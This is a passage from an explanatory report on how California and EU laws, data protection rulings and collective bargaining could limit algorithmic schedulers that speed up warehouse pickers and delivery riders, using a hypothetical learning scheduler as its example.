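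An older California safety rule on repetitive-motion injuries could apply to the made-up scheduler because it does not depend on a quota, but it requires action only after workers are injured. Once doctors have diagnosed such injuries in at least two people doing the same job within 12 months, and the work was the main cause, the employer must try to reduce the exposure. It must consider options such as job rotation, slower pacing and more breaks.

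### California's human check

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026), a commentary that draws on law firms' analyses, employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely primarily on one, a person must first corroborate its output with other information, such as personnel records, managers' evaluations or interviews with witnesses. If the reviewer finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it.

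SB 947 defines an automated system to include data analytics and statistical models that produce a score or recommendation, so a firm can't avoid the law by showing that its software isn't AI. This makes the law broader than many rules written for AI. But it is narrower than AB 701 because it covers the decision to punish, not the pace of work, so the software can still calculate rates and log idle time.

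Suppose the made-up scheduler has raised the team's average to 112 items an hour, and the software flags a picker who still handles 90. The reviewer confirms both figures from the records. The flag is accurate, so the dismissal can go ahead, even though the reviewer has not checked whether the team's pace was safe.

Amazon already had a human check of some kind. In 2018 a lawyer for the company wrote that its system generated warnings and terminations "without input from supervisors", but Amazon said that supervisors could override it. About 300 of the full-time workers at Amazon's Baltimore warehouse, which employed some 2,500, lost their jobs for inefficiency in roughly a year. SmarterArticles connects this to what the researcher Ben Wagner calls "quasi-automation", in which people rubber-stamp a machine's decisions. A conscientious reviewer can still help with individual mistakes, such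 as counting idle time caused by a broken scanner against a worker. One Amazon manager made this kind of correction by deducting the walk to the restroom from a worker's idle time.

The penalty is at most $500 per violation, which is small for a large employer. If a site dismissed 300 people without the required check and each dismissal counted as one violation, it would owe at most $150,000. Workers can't sue under the law, so enforcement depends on the labor commissioner and public prosecutors.

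Workers also learn about the software only after an employer has used it against them. An earlier bill, SB 7, would have required advance notice, but Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, objecting that it would burden businesses using even innocuous tools. A notice after dismissal can help a worker contest the decision, but it comes too late to help her coworkers notice that a new scheduler has sped them up.

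Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1883, that bars employers from using AI surveillance tools to infer workers' emotional states, with an exception for safety. The law could stop a system from reading workers' emotions to learn which of them give in when frightened, but a scheduler that learns from scans can find this out without reading emotions.

### The EU's ban on "undue pressure"

The EU's 2024 Platform Work Directive addresses pressure more directly. Article 12 bars platforms from using automated monitoring or decision-making systems in any way that puts "undue pressure" on platform workers or otherwise endangers their safety or health. Platforms must also assess these systems' risks, including ergonomic and psychosocial ones, and take steps to prevent them.

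This rule can apply even when there is no quota, warning or intention to hurry anyone. If the made-up scheduler directed delivery riders instead of pickers, the ban could apply to it. But the directive does not define "undue", so regulators and courts will have to define it.

The replay method described earlier could help them. Suppose a platform cuts the average delivery from 40 minutes to 34, and replaying its new routes at the riders' old speeds gives 37. Better routes then account for three of the six minutes saved, and faster riding for the other three. Someone must still judge whether those three minutes of faster riding reflect undue pressure, but accident records and surveys of rider fatigue could inform that judgment. A labor inspector would struggle to separate the two effects without the platform's data.

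The directive's other safeguards mostly concern information and review. *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (The Brussels Times, 2026) summarizes them as people's rights to be informed about automated systems, to have a human review significant decisions, and to contest decisions that affect their working conditions. These rights would help a rider whose account the platform had suspended, but if the platform shortened everyone's time limit by two minutes, no single rider would have an obvious decision to contest.

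The ban also protects only riders who count as employees. Self-employed riders get the information and review rights, but Article 12 does not cover them. The directive partly addresses this by presuming that a rider the platform controls is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. The directive does not cover warehouse pickers, because a conventional employer is not a digital labor platform.

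Most EU countries have not yet written the directive into their own law, and only four did so by the deadline of 2 December 2026 (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*). *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted laws by 1 December and that about half of the other 24 countries were debating them. The fourth country appears to be Lithuania, based on the topic labels on a Hungarian account, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026). A directive generally can't be enforced against a private company until national law implements it, so most riders can't yet take a platform to court under the ban.

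Subcontracting may further weaken legal limits on pressure. When a subcontractor employs food-delivery riders, it has legal duties towards them, but another company's software can set their pace. Bronowicka and Kocher (2026), in *Employees without Employers*, support a call by Germany's upper house to make food-delivery platforms employ their riders directly.

### The AI Act's workplace duties

The EU AI Act's high-risk category includes systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance, and systems that allocate tasks based on individual behavior or personal traits. A scheduler that adjusts the gap between containers to each picker's speed would probably qualify. One that uses the same gap for everyone might not, although it could raise the pace just as much.

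Employers who use high-risk systems have fairly light duties. *Towards a quality jobs act* (Pape, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, says they must inform workers before using such a system and ensure human oversight. Telling pickers about the hypothetical scheduler would not lengthen the gaps. A human overseer could lengthen them, but would first have to notice the change and consider it a fault. The system would appear to be working well to a manager who watches output.

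Companies that develop the systems have heavier duties, and a firm that builds a scheduler for its own warehouses counts as a developer. Developers must identify and reduce risks to health and safety. If the system keeps learning in use, they must also reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs. This feedback resembles the ratchet, but a ratcheting target can be an accurate average of what people did, so a developer could deny that it is biased. The duty to reduce health risks is therefore a better basis for challenging a scheduler that wears people out.

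The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest. The Act's ban on inferring emotions at work has applied since February 2025, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. The ban doesn't cover physical states such as pain and fatigue, so it does not stop a firm from measuring whether its schedule tires people.

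The Act's definition of AI leaves another gap. A fixed rule that ranks workers or flags anyone who goes ten minutes without a scan can pressure workers without being AI, so the Act may miss many of the tools in the OECD's survey. For a scheduler that learns, the weakness of the Act's duties is a bigger problem than the definition.

### Data protection in France and Italy

Data protection law can limit what a scheduler records about people. The French regulator, the CNIL, tried to use it that way when it fined Amazon over indicators drawn from workers' scanners. It argued that the indicators kept workers under continuous pressure, that measuring interruptions so precisely could make workers justify every pause, and that flagging very fast scans was excessive. It accepted that supervisors may need live data to help someone or move people between tasks, but said weekly summaries would be enough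 for assessing performance.

On appeal, France's highest administrative court ruled the indicators lawful and objected only to how long Amazon kept them. A firm can therefore argue that it may legitimately measure short pauses and very fast scans. French data protection law now offers little protection against a scheduler that uses such measurements to raise the pace of work.

Even the CNIL's stricter view would not have stopped the made-up scheduler. The scheduler needs only the times when each container arrives and leaves, which the firm has to record anyway to run its robots.

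Limits on storing data can also make harm harder to prove. The French court objected to keeping indicators for 31 days, while AB 701 entitles a California worker to 90 days of speed data. Someone who wants to show that the pace has risen since last year needs records that go back further than either period. A firm could keep task times without names for that purpose and delete the individual indicators early.

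In 2026, Italy's data protection authority ordered Amazon to stop using personal details that managers had recorded about workers at a warehouse near Rome, including their health and union activity. Such an order protects people's privacy and freedom to organize, but it would affect a scheduler only if the scheduler used those details, for example to predict who will put up with a harder route.

Workers can also use data protection law to find out how software treats them. Uber drivers have done so by requesting their data, according to *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026). The article covers a European Trade Union Institute study, which concludes that the European Commission's proposed changes to EU data protection law would weaken the rights of all workers. The institute has ties to unions, but the concern is reasonable because outsiders often have no other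 way to get the records.

### Employers' objections and existing safety law

Employers argue that much of this regulation is unnecessary, costly or both. Pape reports that BusinessEurope, the main European employers' federation, considers job quality in Europe generally good and warns that excessive regulation could harm competitiveness. In California, the employers' lawyer Danielle Ochs objected that requiring "10 hoops" for each tool does not fit how companies work. The cost matters most for smaller firms. *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) cites an October 2026 survey in which 42% of small and medium-sized EU companies already used AI or algorithmic management. AB 701 avoids part of this problem by exempting small warehouses.

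The argument about overlap is stronger than it may seem, because the EU's 1989 framework directive on safety at work already obliges employers to protect workers in every aspect of their work. Employers must adapt the work to the individual and reduce the health effects of "work at a predetermined work-rate". These duties apply even without a stated quota, so they cover the hypothetical scheduler, in warehouses as well as on platforms.

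Its weakness is that it is so general. An inspector has to show that this pace, in this job, endangers people. Washington State tried to show something similar in its case against Amazon and failed. A specific rule, such as a minimum gap between containers, would be easier to check but also easier to get wrong, since a gap that suits light cosmetics may be far too short for drinks.

New rules can also make existing ones harder to enforce. Lind, Hennum Nilsson and colleagues interviewed unions, employers and labor inspectors in Swedish logistics for *(Un)healthy algorithms?* (2026). They found that new EU regulations had stalled national initiatives because the overlap complicated enforcement of existing safety law. This supports the employers' complaint about overlap, but not their conclusion that less regulation is needed. They also found that safety management was ineffective because people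 knew too little about how these systems affect health.

| Rule | What brings it into play | Limits the pressure itself? | Would it stop the made-up scheduler? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 701 | A quota with a penalty | Yes, if the quota prevents breaks or safe work | No |
| SB 947 | Discipline or dismissal based mainly on software | No | No |
| Platform Work Directive | Automated systems on a platform | Yes, for employees | Possibly on a platform, but not in a warehouse |
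| AI Act | High-risk AI | Partly, through developers' duty to reduce health risks | Only if someone identifies the pace as a health risk |
| Data protection law | Use of personal data | No | No, though it may restrict the data |
| EU framework directive on safety | Any risk from work | Yes, in general terms | Yes, if an inspector can prove the risk |

### The planned Quality Jobs Act

The Commission plans to extend protection to conventional workplaces with a Quality Jobs Act, but it had not adopted the proposal by early December 2026. Teraz.sk's *Odborári žiadajú EK prepracovať zákon o kvalitných pracovných miestach* (2026) gives 15 December as the expected date and reports that unions want the Commission to rework the text.

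The last consultation, in July, gives some idea of what the act may say. The European Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026) lists aims for algorithmic management, which are to make automated decisions more transparent and "human-centred" and to protect employees from excessive monitoring. Meeting these aims would not necessarily slow the made-up scheduler, which could be fully transparent and monitor nobody closely. The act's chapter on safety may matter more, because Pape expects that it could address psychosocial and ergonomic risks, which include the effects of pace.

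The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) says non-binding measures will not bring the change workers need. In December 2025, the European Parliament called for a directive on algorithmic management that would cover transparency, human oversight and workers' right to be consulted.

Aloisi and De Stefano, two labor law scholars, propose rules that would do more about pace. Employers would have to assess a system's health risks before introducing it and throughout its use, and suspend it if it proved harmful. They would stay responsible even if another company supplied the software. If the repeated assessments measure how fast people do the same task, they could catch a change that a check of the software's documentation would miss, such as a scheduler learning to close the gaps only after its first month.

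Even a strong proposal would take time. The Commission proposed the Platform Work Directive in December 2021, and the deadline for putting it into national law came five years later. At the same speed, a new directive would reach national law around the end of 2031.

### Bargaining over the design

Bargaining can set limits that suit one workplace, and it doesn't have to wait for new legislation. Aloisi and De Stefano distinguish it from consultation, because workers who hear about a system shortly before the firm installs it have no real influence over it. In their view, bargaining should cover both whether a firm introduces a system and how it works. They support this view with the OECD's experiment in three German firms.

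German works councils have unusually strong rights over monitoring at work. An employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technology that can monitor workers' behavior or performance, even if monitoring isn't its purpose. If the employer and council can't agree, a conciliation board decides. The council can also call in an outside expert when it has to assess AI. A scheduler that learns from individual workers' scans would almost certainly need an agreement, even if no one had set a quota.

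The right to bargain does not determine what the parties agree to. Members of the European Parliament who toured Amazon's German and Polish sites still described a countdown after each scan. A works council may concentrate on privacy and job security, or accept a faster pace in return for higher pay. Some workers may prefer that exchange, but the faster pace also applies to people who join later or have weaker backs.

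Italy requires a union agreement or official permission for equipment that allows remote monitoring, but exempts tools that workers need for the job. An employer could argue that a scanner is such a tool. If that argument succeeded, the requirement would not cover the scheduler's main source of data.

In Sweden, Lind and colleagues found that unions were learning about algorithmic management, informing their members and bargaining over it. Swedish unions have extensive rights to take part in decisions, but the share of blue-collar workers who belong to one fell from 88% in 1995 to 59% in 2023. Where there is no union, as in most American warehouses, workers depend on the law or on the firm's own choices.

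A collective agreement can also keep a shared target from ratcheting upward by fixing it, so that workers no longer have to trust one another to hold back. Employers can fairly object that the same power could protect a needlessly slow pace. Jointly measured time standards, with the right to request a new measurement when the equipment changes, would partly answer that objection.

For the made-up scheduler, the parties could agree on a minimum gap between containers, such as the 10 to 15 seconds that Amazon's Project Soteria proposed to test. Because the scheduler keeps learning, it may later start hurrying people in other ways. The agreement could therefore also require new talks whenever the average time for the same task falls by more than, say, 5% without a change in equipment or layout. The drop from 36 seconds to 32 is 11%, so it would trigger new talks even though nobody had stated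 a quota.
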